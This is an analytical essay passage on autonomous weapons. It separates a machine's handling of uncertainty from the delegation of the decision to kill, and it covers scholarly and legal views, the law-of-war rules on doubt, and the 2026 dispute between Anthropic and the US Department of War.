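Ordinary cases show that the two questions are separate, but experts combine them, partly because of how the machines work. In the tank-hunter, a single score both measures uncertainty about a vehicle and triggers the dive, so an engineer who moves the threshold changes both how cautious the weapon is and which vehicles it destroys. An officer looking at a picture can be certain that a vehicle is an enemy tank and still decide not to attack it, whereas the tank-hunter's program attacks once the score reaches the threshold.

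In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), the philosopher Kate Devitt applies the theory of knowledge to these weapons. She gives the example of a drone that normally checks a target with its own image recognition, a human operator, and confirmation from other surveillance. If its communications fail, it has only its camera and software. Devitt says this may not be enough to justify a belief about the target, so the drone may have to withdraw.

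This is sensible advice about doubt, but the operator appears in the example as a source of evidence, alongside the camera. When the link drops, the drone loses the operator's observations and may also lose the person whose permission it needed. Better software could make up for the missing observations but could not supply the permission.

### Words that cover both

"Decide" can mean anything from branching to judging, as the tank-hunter's case showed. "Autonomy" is at least as ambiguous. Bhuta and Pantazopoulos (2016), in *Autonomy and uncertainty*, reviewed the definitions used at a UN expert meeting and found that military experts, computer scientists and lawyers meant substantially different things by the word.

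*A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, defines an autonomous weapon by abilities that bear on both questions. The weapon must be able to change its own internal states to pursue a goal in a changing environment, and it may also be able to change the rules by which it does so. It must also be able to identify, select and attack a target without anyone's intervention. Adapting to surroundings affects how predictable the weapon is, while attacking without intervention concerns who picks the target. People might say that a tank-hunting weapon has "more autonomy" when it learns to steer around trees, which makes it more adaptive but gives it no new authority. They might say the same when its orders change from "those six tanks" to "any tank in the square", which gives it more authority without making it more adaptive.

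Some people define an autonomous weapon as one that finds and fires on targets by itself and obeys the law of war while doing so. Bhuta and Pantazopoulos call this a "fantastic ideal type" and warn that it hides uncertainty altogether. The definition assumes that the machine makes no unlawful mistakes, so the only question left is whether such a weapon offends human dignity. Lawyers can say only that the weapon is lawful if the engineers' claims are true, and nobody asks how the army should test it.

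The word "select" is also ambiguous. The ICRC once defined it to include detecting and identifying a target, so a report that a weapon "selected the wrong vehicle" could mean either that the weapon mistook an excavator for a tank or that it correctly recognised a tank that nobody had authorised it to attack.

### Human control as the remedy for both

People recommend human control both to prevent mistakes and to keep machines from having too much authority. Devitt compares two archers. The expert has meaningful human control over the shot because she allows for the wind and fires during a lull. The novice also wants to hit the bullseye, but he lacks meaningful control because he cannot reliably get the arrow there. Control in this comparison means skill. Both archers chose the target, so the novice lacks control even though he has not delegated the choice.

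Devitt then imagines a child walking into a building after somebody has fired at it. A projectile that could abort would prevent a harm, which seems just to her. She next imagines a weapon that compares the harm from striking different corners of the building, faster than any person could, and picks a corner. If the reasoning is robust, she writes, "the ends seem to justify it", though she asks whether the weapon would still be under meaningful human control.

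The two abilities bring the same benefit, fewer deaths, but they give the machine different powers. The abort can only spare people whom a human order had put in danger. Picking a corner may save five people on the east side by killing two on the west side, and no person chose those two. (Devitt sets out to show how knowledge bears on these weapons, not to settle whether they are ethical.)

Human control needs a different test for each problem. It reduces error only if the person catches mistakes that the machine would have made, and the experiments on automation bias show that people often don't. It settles who has authority as long as nothing happens without the person's approval, even if that approval is hasty. An army that adds an operator who approves everything can therefore truthfully say that a human makes every decision, even though its weapons mistakenly hit as many excavators as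 before.

### What the commander no longer knows

Delegation also makes the commander uncertain about which target the weapon will hit. Even if the tank-hunter never mistook anything else for a tank, a commander with twelve enemy tanks in the square and no idea where the weapon would search first would have only a one-in-twelve chance of naming the tank it destroys. An operator who picks a vehicle on a blurry video feed, by contrast, knows which vehicle the weapon will hit but not what it is.

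Blanchard and colleagues use the term "predictability problem" to mean that people can foresee a deployed weapon's behaviour only with limited certainty. They quote a 2021 ICRC recommendation to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Such a rule would restrict delegation indirectly, because the easiest way to make a weapon that searches for targets predictable is to limit the area and duration of its search. But the rule would allow a weapon to choose freely among twelve tanks in an empty desert if the army could describe the likely effects well enough. Blanchard and colleagues add that predictability is a matter of degree, and that a very unpredictable weapon might be acceptable if it could do only negligible harm.

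### The argument over a ban

The campaign for a ban has relied on both questions at different times. An essay on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, written around 2022, points out that campaigners had no photographs of victims or statistics of widespread harm, unlike those in most earlier campaigns against particular weapons. They had to persuade governments about harms that had mostly not happened yet. They drew analogies with existing air defences, and films such as *Slaughterbots* made the possible consequences vivid.

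One reply to arguments like these is "we don't know yet", which opponents of a ban used effectively, according to Duck of Minerva. They asked for more research before any "hasty decisions", since better technology might comply with the law of war. American officials said that testing would show whether the weapons worked as intended. Some governments insisted on agreeing a definition first, or defined autonomy so narrowly that no existing weapon qualified and none would in the foreseeable future.

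Campaigners therefore gradually shifted from arguing about the weapons' likely consequences to arguing from principle. They argued that killing people on the basis of sensor data would be wrong even if the machine could tell civilians from combatants. More testing cannot answer this objection, which applies even if the tests go well.

The essay attributes the confusion to strategy, since campaigners gain attention by presenting a problem as certain and their opponents gain time by keeping it uncertain. That may well explain why the campaign changed its emphasis, but it doesn't affect whether the principle is sound. The essay also calls uncertainty a "social construct", which seems to go too far. Diplomats can exaggerate or play down doubt, but Shaya's radar network did much worse on unfamiliar ground regardless of what anyone said.

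Campaigners still make the older argument about error and unpredictability. *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) relies mainly on it. The piece argues that autonomous weapons would have difficulty telling civilians from combatants, would miss subtle signs of what people intend, and might be biased. It adds that their opacity would make it hard to hold anyone accountable. Better software might fix the first two problems, but a ban on machines selecting targets would not by itself stop biased software from recommending targets to a human operator.

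The arguments also don't divide neatly between the two questions. Someone can oppose delegating the decision to kill because it would let a small group command a huge force without needing soldiers who might refuse. That objection is about consequences other than mistakes, so a government's promise that its weapons will be accurate does not answer it.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads what the US administration now calls the Department of War, signed a memorandum setting out its AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services within 180 days and called for models free of suppliers' limits on lawful military uses. Human Rights Watch wrote that the memorandum "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgment over the use of force. The memorandum does not mention that requirement,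 but in it Hegseth orders officials to bring existing AI policy into line with the strategy's aims.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive explained why on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons, and that without proper oversight, nobody could rely on the weapons to show the judgement of trained troops. But he also thought that they might prove critical to national defence, and he offered to help make them more reliable.

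The next day, Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) gave unreliability as the only reason for the limit on weapons, whereas it described surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. If the company had thought it wrong in itself to let a machine choose whom to kill, the statement would have been an obvious place to say so.

Amodei went further in an interview that evening, published as CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He separated the danger of shooting the wrong person from what he called oversight. He imagined ten million drones under one person or a small group, and asked "who is holding the button and who can say no". This worry is mostly about too few people holding too much authority, and it would remain even if they picked every target by hand. He came closer to the question of delegation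 when he listed, among fundamental principles, the right of officers to make decisions about war and "not turn it over completely to a machine". Yet he also said Anthropic was "not categorically against" fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic objected on grounds of both reliability and authority, but reliability was the main ground and the only one that appeared in every statement. The objection about authority was conditional, since Amodei wanted a conversation about oversight and did not rule out the weapons permanently. If the models became reliable and Congress set rules for oversight, little in these statements would count against the weapons.

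The Department's stated ground was the government's authority over a supplier. The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain ‘risk’*. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later said operational control belonged to the president and the Department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Neither claimed that machines should have authority to choose targets, and AP reported Parnell as saying that the Pentagon did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement".

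In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, defended more autonomy with the example of having 90 seconds to stop a Chinese hypersonic missile that a human operator might not be able to make out. He thought an autonomous response would carry little risk because it would happen in space. He also asked who could object to a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. In both examples, a mistake would do little harm. But missiles and drones have nobody in them, so the examples don't settle whether a machine should choose which people to attack.

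Michael says that Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile and for a drone swarm, and that he rejected this approach because he could not predict every use over the next twenty years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account. If he is right about the exceptions, they fit an objection based on risk better than one based on principle.

Michael also wanted a "reliable, steady partner" who would not "wig out in the middle". He meant a system that does not stop when the military needs it, whereas Anthropic means one that does not attack the wrong person. After an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, Michael said in a memorandum that he doubted the company would keep its software working, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and denied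 having a remote "kill switch". The appeals court shared the Department's concern about models "shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

A weapon that aborts under uncertainty is reliable in Anthropic's sense but may be unreliable in Michael's. Whether it should abort is a question about handling uncertainty, but the company and the Department were also arguing about who should decide. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the two cases in San Francisco, seems to have noticed this second dispute. In remarks reposted by the site techyes, she contrasted Anthropic's position that Claude was not safe for these uses with the Department's position that commanders must decide what is safe. She said it was not her role to settle that debate.

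The courts considered narrower questions. In August Lin struck down one of the Department's two designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, ruling that it was unlawful retaliation for the company's views. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), two of the judges had suggested at the May hearing that the unpredictability of AI tools helped justify excluding the company. Amodei had cited the same unpredictability as a reason to keep Claude out of weapons. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably grant it.

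In a brief to the California court, described in Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court* (2026), four organisations argued that both sides had overlooked the danger to civilians from semi-autonomous uses of AI, and that Anthropic's limit does not address it. This is a strong objection if the limit is based on reliability, because a model too error-prone to choose targets will also make errors in its recommendations, and an operator may approve them. A limit that applies only when no human approves the strike makes more sense as a rule about who may decide to kill.

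### Two inferences that fail

People can mistake a weapon's aborting when unsure for a human making the decision. Suppose that over a month the tank-hunter examines 200 vehicles, aborts 190 times and attacks ten. Engineers raise the threshold, and the next month it aborts 199 times and attacks one. Nine more vehicles survive, which may be a great improvement, but a person chose none of the vehicles attacked in either month.

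An abort rule reduces the danger of a weapon but does not show who picked the remaining target. It can seem to keep the decision to kill with people because people wrote the rule and an officer may later consider a spared vehicle, but both facts concern only the vehicles that the weapon leaves alone. Blanchard and colleagues list fail-safe mechanisms, geographical limits and limits on operating time among the measures that reduce a weapon's risk, and an abort rule is the same kind of measure.

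It is also a mistake to infer that a weapon decided to kill because it continued despite doubt. An artillery shell continues whatever happens after the gun fires. Devitt notes that if the situation changes while a weapon is in flight, people have mostly accepted the resulting deaths as terrible but not immoral. Nobody says that the shell decided anything. Nor does the drone decide to kill when it loses its link and flies on to the target its operator chose. Its designers may deserve blame for not making it turn away, and blaming a decision by the drone would understate their responsibility.

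If the tank-hunter dives on a vehicle that no person chose, the machine has selected the target, whether its confidence is 0.6 or 0.99. The lower confidence makes the strike more reckless, but the commander had already delegated the decision by launching the weapon under those orders.

### How cleanly they separate

A better reason for treating the two questions as one is that any decision to use force involves some uncertainty, and deciding to fire partly means deciding that the evidence is good enough. How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. On this view, a soldier who judges that a 0.9 probability of a correct identification is enough to risk a stranger's life has already made a large part of the decision to kill. A machine that handles the uncertainty would therefore make much of that decision itself.

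Blanchard and colleagues provide some support for this. In their framework, a threshold for tolerable risk depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, and on a community's "risk appetite", which reflects its values and goals. They want representatives of the affected groups to settle such thresholds together, but admit it is hard to say which community counts internationally. The quarry driver's village would probably set a stricter threshold than the army that launched the weapon.

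With a fixed threshold, a defender of the distinction can reply that people have made this value judgement and the machine only applies it. This is no longer true if the machine sets the threshold. Suppose an operator picks a vehicle and launches a weapon at it, and on the way the weapon estimates a 0.9 probability that the vehicle is a tank. The weapon also estimates H, the harm of a mistaken strike. If its estimate is 20B, the threshold is about 0.95 and it aborts. If its estimate is 5B, the threshold is about 0.83 and it strikes. The operator's choice and the probability are the same in both cases, so the weapon's estimate of the harm determines whether the people inside live.

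Engineers could limit this by setting in advance how much a civilian life counts against a tank and letting the software estimate only how many people are present. But the software might instead learn that weight from strikes that commanders approved in the past. The weapon would then apply a weight in every doubtful case, even though nobody had stated one.

The two questions are still different despite this objection. Even if all doubt were removed and the weapon never made a mistake, it would still have to pick one of the twelve tanks, so a decision to kill involves more than choosing how to act under doubt.

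How a weapon handles uncertainty and whether it is given the decision to kill are independent questions when people fix in advance what the weapon must do at each level of doubt. They are not fully independent when the weapon estimates for itself how bad a mistake would be and continues or aborts on that basis, because it then has authority over whether a strike goes ahead, even if a person chose the target. Defining delegation as letting the weapon choose the victim leaves out this authority, so an army could keep a human choice of target and still hand over a substantial part of the decision to kill.

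## What the law of war requires in case of doubt

Additional Protocol I gives attackers three duties when they are unsure of a target. They must presume that it is civilian, do what they can to find out more, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful. The United States has not joined the treaty, but Schmitt and Thurnher, who then taught at the US Naval War College, explain in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that most of these rules reflect customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty. The rules don't mention machines, so it is not obvious whose doubt triggers these duties when an autonomous weapon searches for targets, or whether a weapon that aborts an attack has done what the law requires.

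### The presumption of civilian status

Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Schmitt and Thurnher note that attackers must also apply this presumption when they estimate how many civilians a strike would harm, so it covers people near the target. For example, the tank-hunter might find an enemy tank in the open with four unidentified men beside it. Even if there is no doubt about the tank, the attacker must count the men as civilians if there is real doubt about them. A weapon that checks only its score for the tank would not apply the presumption to the men.

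Article 52(3) contains a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. An attacker who doubts whether the enemy is using such an object for military action must presume that the enemy is not. Lawyers disagree about whether this presumption binds states outside the treaty. Its wording covers doubt about how an object is used, not about what the object is. If the software recognised an excavator but could not tell whether it was digging trenches for the enemy, Article 52(3) would apply. The doubt about the vehicle under the trees is whether it is an excavator at all, and the Protocol has no express presumption for that. Schmitt and Thurnher would analyse objects in much the same way as people, which seems right here, because an excavator would probably have a civilian in the cab.

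Neither article specifies who must be in doubt. The legal scholar Damian Copeland, whom Sari cites, argues that words such as "doubt" describe human thinking, so a state may require people to apply this rule themselves. Sari replies that the rule prescribes what must happen when the information is insufficient, not who applies the standard. On his view, a weapon complies if it holds fire whenever its confidence is too low, because it then does not treat the vehicle as a military objective.

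This argument is persuasive for strikes that the weapon aborts, because the quarry driver is equally safe whether a low score or a gunner's hesitation prevented the attack. It is less conclusive for strikes that go ahead. If the software gives an excavator a score of 0.99, the score is too high to count as doubt, even though a commander who knew about the quarry might have had considerable doubt. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest asking whether a reasonable human attacker with all the information available to the weapon would have fired. This test would reveal a threshold that was set too low, but not a weapon that lacked information people at headquarters had. That failure has to come under the duty to verify.

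### Finding out more

Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take every feasible step to check that the target is a military objective. Sari reports that, under the UK's military manual, this duty can fall on anyone from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier, provided that the person has some discretion over how to carry out the attack. Feasible means practicable in the circumstances, and armies may take into account the risk to their own forces and other demands on their reconnaissance aircraft. An early draft would have obliged attackers to "ensure" that they had identified their targets correctly, but governments rejected this as unrealistic. An attacker who did everything feasible and still hit a civilian excavator by mistake has not broken this rule.

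Aborting keeps the weapon from attacking something that nobody has verified, which is valuable, but the duty to verify targets also applies to every vehicle the weapon does attack. Suppose the tank-hunter scores a parked vehicle at 0.96, just above its threshold, and a second pass from the other side would take thirty seconds. If the vehicle is not about to move and nobody is shooting at the weapon, attacking at once probably breaches the duty, even though the score was above the threshold. Schmitt and Thurnher say that attackers must make full use of the weapon's own sensors. They say attackers must also use outside help that would measurably improve identification, such as a scout aircraft sent ahead, unless the risk to that aircraft or the need for it elsewhere outweighs the benefit.

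### Calling off an attack

Under Article 57(2)(b), attackers must call off or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, or that harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The article does not specify to whom this must become apparent. If a bomb's seeker detects a red cross and the bomb turns away, the machine has done what the rule requires, even though no person knew about the red cross.

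It is harder for a machine to judge whether harm to civilians would be excessive. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that people could set a limit in advance. They think it would generally be reasonable in intense fighting to accept one civilian death for an enemy tank, and that software might raise the limit if it found a concentration of tanks. A commander who thought that destroying a tank did not justify any civilian deaths at that stage of the war could not use such a weapon. Sari notes that almost everyone agrees today's AI cannot make this kind of judgement. As an alternative, he describes a weapon that disengages whenever it detects a risk to civilians. It would not have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, but it would be much less useful, and if it also had to avoid all damage to civilian property, it might hardly ever strike.

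The ICRC does not accept that technical features such as self-deactivation fulfil the duty of precaution by themselves. Attackers must keep collecting information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack, so instructions issued beforehand are not enough. This seems right, because a weapon can react only to what its designers built it to detect. If headquarters learns by telephone that refugees have entered the target area, a weapon programmed to abort when it detects a red cross will not react to that news. A weapon may also abort for reasons unrelated to the law. As Sari describes, the Harpy breaks off its attack if the radar it is diving at stops transmitting, but a silent enemy radar is still a lawful target.

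If a drone loses its radio link and flies on to the vehicle its operator chose, nothing new can become apparent to the operator, and the law doesn't demand the impossible. But Article 57 also requires an army to choose, as far as feasible, the weapon likely to cause the least civilian harm. The ICRC says this may oblige an army to choose a weapon that people can stop over one they cannot. Schmitt and Thurnher, who oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, would similarly forbid an army to use one if a human-controlled weapon would cause less civilian harm without lowering the chance of success or putting its operator at significant risk.

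### How much doubt is too much

Some doubt remains in almost every attack, so the rules need to specify how much doubt matters. States have not agreed on a threshold. Sari collects the standards from military manuals and the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol. They can be applied to the vehicle under the trees, assuming its score of 0.6 is accurate.

| Source | Standard | The vehicle at 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
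| Red Cross commentary | Even "slight doubt" obliges planners to seek more information | Look again |
| UK manual | The target gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial" | Almost certainly hold fire |
| Norwegian manual | It must be more likely than not that the target is lawful | Standard met |
| French and Spanish manuals | "Reasonable certainty" | Hold fire |
| US manual | An honest, good-faith belief that goes beyond "mere speculation" | Unclear |

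The Red Cross standard looks the strictest, but it governs when planners must look further and doesn't by itself determine when they must call off the attack. Many lawyers still reject it because intelligence in war is rarely complete. The Norwegian standard looks the loosest, but even under it a commander could not attack at a score of 0.6 if another look was feasible, because the duty to verify applies separately. The two standards therefore conflict less than the terms "slight" and "more likely than not" suggest. They diverge when a commander has to decide at a score of 0.6 and nobody can learn any more.

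The US standard is the hardest to apply to a machine, because software has no beliefs. The commander must instead believe, roughly, that whatever the weapon attacks will be an enemy tank. A commander could believe this in good faith after reading an impressive test result, without knowing that the network had learned to recognise the ground around the tanks. The US manual partly addresses this problem, since the first precaution it lists is to review the accuracy and reliability of the information behind an attack, which for an autonomous weapon ought to include the tests.

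A standard written as a probability is easier to program, but whether a weapon meets it still depends on where the army uses the weapon. The hypothetical drone that confuses school buses with armoured vehicles would pass Norway's test where it meets equal numbers of each, but fail where buses outnumber armoured vehicles by a hundred to one. To apply the standard, a lawyer must therefore consider the local traffic before approving a threshold.

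### Fixed and sliding standards

Schmitt and Schauss (2019) write in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that abstract discussions tend to treat the required certainty as a single threshold at which the attacker is "certain enough". Sari reports that they instead think the required certainty changes with the military advantage of the attack and the danger of a mistake. He agrees and calls the search for a fixed threshold misconceived. He finds the same intuition in earlier writers, including the legal scholar Adil Haque, who wrote about killing in the fog of war in 2012. Schmitt and Schauss's standard changes in the same direction as the threshold formula for when a strike is worth the risk.

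A sliding standard fits cases that a fixed one handles badly. A crew with a minute to stop a missile cannot wait for the certainty that a commander should want before attacking a vehicle parked beside a quarry. But a sliding standard may also require too little certainty. If sparing a real tank would do twice as much harm as killing the quarry driver, the formula allows a strike when the vehicle has only about a one-in-three chance of being a tank. Attacking a person while thinking that he is probably a civilian is hard to reconcile with presuming that he is one. A reasonable compromise might use Norway's standard as a minimum and require more certainty as the danger of a mistake increases.

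Fixed standards also have practical advantages. Soldiers can learn them, courts can apply them, and a commander cannot lower them by exaggerating a target's value. An autonomous weapon needs a numerical threshold of certainty, or a rule for calculating one, before it can attack. People could follow the sliding standard by setting the threshold separately for each mission, based on the target and the state of the fighting, and then preventing the software from changing it.

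### Programming doubt into a weapon

Schmitt and Thurnher give deliberately simple illustrations of how software might measure doubt and respond to it. Engineers would assign values to what the sensors detect. A small figure might be a child, so the probability that the person is a combatant would fall sharply. The probability would be much higher for a person firing a missile. The weapon would hold fire when the doubt reached a set level. That level might be fixed during development, set before each launch or changed by radio during the mission. Future software might also adjust it according to rules that people had written, such as accepting more doubt about vehicles that move towards friendly forces. At the time, they wrote, no such weapons had "even left the drawing board".

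A hostile vehicle is more dangerous when it is approaching, which is a good reason to accept more doubt before firing on approaching vehicles. But this also lowers the standard for firing on civilians who approach. Families fleeing the fighting may drive towards the same lines, and the Airbus that the USS Vincennes shot down was approaching the ship. A designer would need to know how many approaching vehicles are likely to be civilian, and that number can change within hours.

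Their account of responsibility is more convincing. They concede that machines are unlikely to make the law's subjective judgements for the foreseeable future, including how much doubt is too much. People make these judgements when they program the weapon and again when a commander sends it into a particular battle. The software only applies "shut-down criteria", which determine when it disengages or asks an operator. Like rules of engagement, these can be stricter than the law. This arrangement requires the commander to understand the values built into the weapon and not to deploy it where they are unsuitable. Relying on those values also becomes less reasonable as time passes after they were last set, for example because local people have changed their routines.

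On this account, it is the commander who must consider any doubts, and must do so in advance. The commander can do this for foreseeable doubts, such as whether excavators look like tanks from above, but not for a doubt that would occur only to someone looking at the particular vehicle.

### Who verifies the target, and when

The ICRC and Sari disagree about whether the law lets a machine deal with such doubts after launch. Sari divides verification into four elements. These are gathering information about the possible target, assessing how reliable that information is, deciding whether the target counts as a military objective in law (legal characterisation), and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that the information and the legal decision concern (individuation).

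Sari then asks who performs each element with two kinds of weapon, one modelled on the Harpy and the other on the Israeli SPICE-250, a guided bomb that recognises targets from learned images. An operator normally assigns a target to each SPICE-250, so he imagines a version that searches an area by itself.

| Element | Radar hunter like the Harpy | Bomb that searches using learned images |
| --- | --- | --- |
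| Gathering information | People build the library of radar signatures, and the weapon detects emissions | People study the types of target, and the weapon searches the area |
| Assessing reliability | People set the required certainty, and the weapon checks the match | The same, except that the weapon matches learned features |
| Legal characterisation | People, before launch | People, before launch, unless the weapon changes its own profiles |
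| Individuation | The weapon, just before it strikes | The weapon, which must also track the object until impact |

The Harpy does only a modest share of the work of identifying lawful targets because it detects the same hostile emission that makes the radar a lawful target. The image-based weapon and the tank-hunter rely on substitutes, such as a shape or a heat pattern, which may match the wrong object. Sari says that if such a weapon also adjusted its own target profiles or thresholds, it would be harder to distinguish applying a legal category from changing it.

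The ICRC would let machines perform technical tasks but leave every judgement about lawfulness to people. Since people do not intervene after activating the weapon, they must make these judgements beforehand, for every strike it could carry out. The ICRC's main reason is that a person's protection from attack depends on context. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses protection for as long as the theft lasts. A soldier laying down a rifle may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because some states treat it as a sign of surrender and others as a request to talk. The ICRC denies that anyone can reduce such assessments to numbers in a target profile.

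Sari replies that the duty concerns the specific object under attack, not its category. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, judges likewise required the lawfulness of attacks to be decided case by case, not from the character of the zones where they took place. When the tank-hunter takes off, the commander has no particular vehicle to verify, so part of the duty continues until the weapon has found one. Sari argues that if only people may complete that part, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a position that neither the ICRC nor most states hold. He concludes that a machine may perform any of the four elements, and in some circumstances all of them, if it meets the standard that the law sets for people.

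His dilemma overlooks closed areas, where people can verify every possible target before launch, as the ICRC demands, and still let the weapon choose among them. Suppose scouts have watched an uninhabited stretch of desert for two days and confirmed that every vehicle in it is an enemy tank. The commander does not know which tank the weapon will hit, but he has verified them all. Another vehicle might drive in later, which is why the ICRC wants strict limits on the area and the time.

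In the case of the working quarry, Sari is right that nobody can finish verifying targets before launch. The ICRC would conclude that the army must not send the weapon there, at least if civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger a strike. Sari would ask whether the weapon can tell tanks from excavators well enough. The wording of Article 57 slightly favours his view, since it specifies who bears the duty but not what tools they may use. The ICRC's position seems the safer policy while scores are as unreliable in unfamiliar conditions as the tests on radar images suggest. But that is a reason to distrust present machines, and it would no longer hold if they improved enough.

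There is also some tension in the ICRC's position. It holds that people can make legal assessments only before activation, yet it wants them to supervise the weapon afterwards and cancel attacks that turn out to be unlawful, which requires another legal assessment.

The two positions differ less on when a machine should defer to a person. Sari thinks that if people can feasibly do part of the verification, and with more certainty than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires involving them. So when the radio works, the vehicle is parked, and an operator can check with a unit near the quarry, asking the operator is a legal requirement rather than just a design option. If the operator would see only the same picture and the same 0.6, asking adds nothing, and the duty gives little reason to do it. Sari also allows an army to leave people out if involving them would slow the attack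 so much that it lost its military value.

### Wood's command centre

The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and attack only the former. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2026) defends autonomous weapons by arguing that critics wrongly apply this rule to the weapons themselves. The rule binds attackers, and weapons such as rifles and bombs have never made this distinction. In his view, an autonomous weapon cannot attack in the legal sense because it is not an agent. It only executes processes for the people who deployed it.

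Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians working among the soldiers. He assumes that the centre's importance could justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker has a bomb that would kill everyone inside and a small armed drone that picks out people by their combat dress or weapons. The drone would kill all the soldiers, but also three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The commander knows this. Wood concludes that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too, and that the law would normally oblige the commander to use the drone because it would kill fewer civilians.

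The comparison of deaths is hard to fault, but it does not address the rule of doubt. The bomb kills the cleaner because she is in the building, whereas the drone classifies her as a fighter and shoots her. Wood answers that the commander's target is the building in both cases. But if the commander sent a soldier known to mistake mops for rifles, few lawyers would say that the soldier could ignore the presumption of civilian status because his commander had sent him to attack a building. Wood notes that some scholars, including Haque, treat distinction and discrimination as separate legal requirements. If they are, showing that the drone's attack is not indiscriminate does not show that it respects distinction.

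The details of the example also count against using the drone as described. The drone recognises every soldier by combat dress, with high reliability, and its mistakes come from trying to recognise weapons. If the commander can switch off weapon recognition, the drone would probably still kill the soldiers and spare most or all of the civilians, so the duty to take feasible precautions would require him to switch it off. The drone as described may be better than the bomb, but the law requires the best feasible option, and a drone that handled doubt better would be preferable to both.

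Wood's argument is stronger in civil wars, where fighters often wear no uniform and civilians may carry guns for protection. He says that attackers who cannot tell them apart must often hold fire until someone takes a direct part in the fighting. A human soldier who waits may be killed first. Schmitt and Thurnher note that a machine need not protect itself, so an army could program it to hold fire until fired upon, even if that meant losing it. In these wars, a machine might apply the presumption more strictly than a frightened person would. It would miss lookouts and people who carry supplies, and Wood accepts that a cautious program would treat them as civilians.

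Wood is close to the ICRC on some points. If everything after deployment is merely the execution of a process, the commander has to deal with all doubt at or before deployment, as the ICRC also says. The ICRC infers that armies may deploy these weapons only under narrow conditions, while Wood infers that commanders must know their weapons and choose suitable places for them. He thinks that a weapon's poor sensors restrict where its user may send it and do not excuse the user. But he and the ICRC remain far apart on cases like the quarry. Wood discusses an anti-tank weapon that might hit construction vehicles, which is almost the same case, and thinks that its use could be lawful if destroying the tanks was vital and no more discriminating weapon was available.

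### Whether the law requires discretion

All of these writers accept that some autonomous weapons can be lawful. In *An Administrative Law Approach to the Problem of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Lieblich and Benvenisti (2014) start from a different view of war, observing that most wars are now fought between a state and armed groups, without clear limits in space or time. They compare military force in such wars to administrative action, in which officials exercise public power over individuals. In a later chapter, *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, they argue that states must therefore respect the basic principles of administrative law, above all the duty to exercise proper discretion. According to Sari's summary, they conclude that these weapons are unlawful because automated systems cannot exercise the discretion that the law requires.

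Administrative law gives this argument some force. In many countries, an official who must decide individual cases may not adopt a rigid rule and then refuse to hear why someone's case is different. Similarly, a weapon with a threshold of 0.95 cannot consider a reason that its designers did not anticipate, even if it gives the right result nearly every time. If the duty of discretion applies at the moment of attack, no abort rule can satisfy it, because an abort rule is also fixed in advance. In that case, better handling of uncertainty would not make the weapon lawful. This is the only legal argument here under which delegation itself is the breach.

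But human soldiers often have little discretion at that moment either. A gunner ordered to shell a trench must refuse if the order is manifestly unlawful, but otherwise he is not supposed to reconsider whether to shell it, since the order is largely meant to settle that. Long-range missiles allow no discretion in their last minutes of flight, and few lawyers think this makes them illegal. Lieblich and Benvenisti could reply that somebody exercised discretion about that particular trench or building before firing, whereas nobody does so about the vehicle that the tank-hunter finds. This difference is real, but Articles 50, 52 and 57 don't mention it, so the argument depends on a duty from another branch of law.

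Whether that duty applies in war may depend on the kind of war. A state that watches a district for years and kills selected suspects there resembles an official deciding cases, and the men loading a lorry at night have a good claim that someone should consider their case. The crew of an enemy tank in a battle between two armies has a much weaker claim, because the law lets the other side attack them as combatants without inquiring into what each of them has done.

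## Moral objections that remain if the machine handles doubt well

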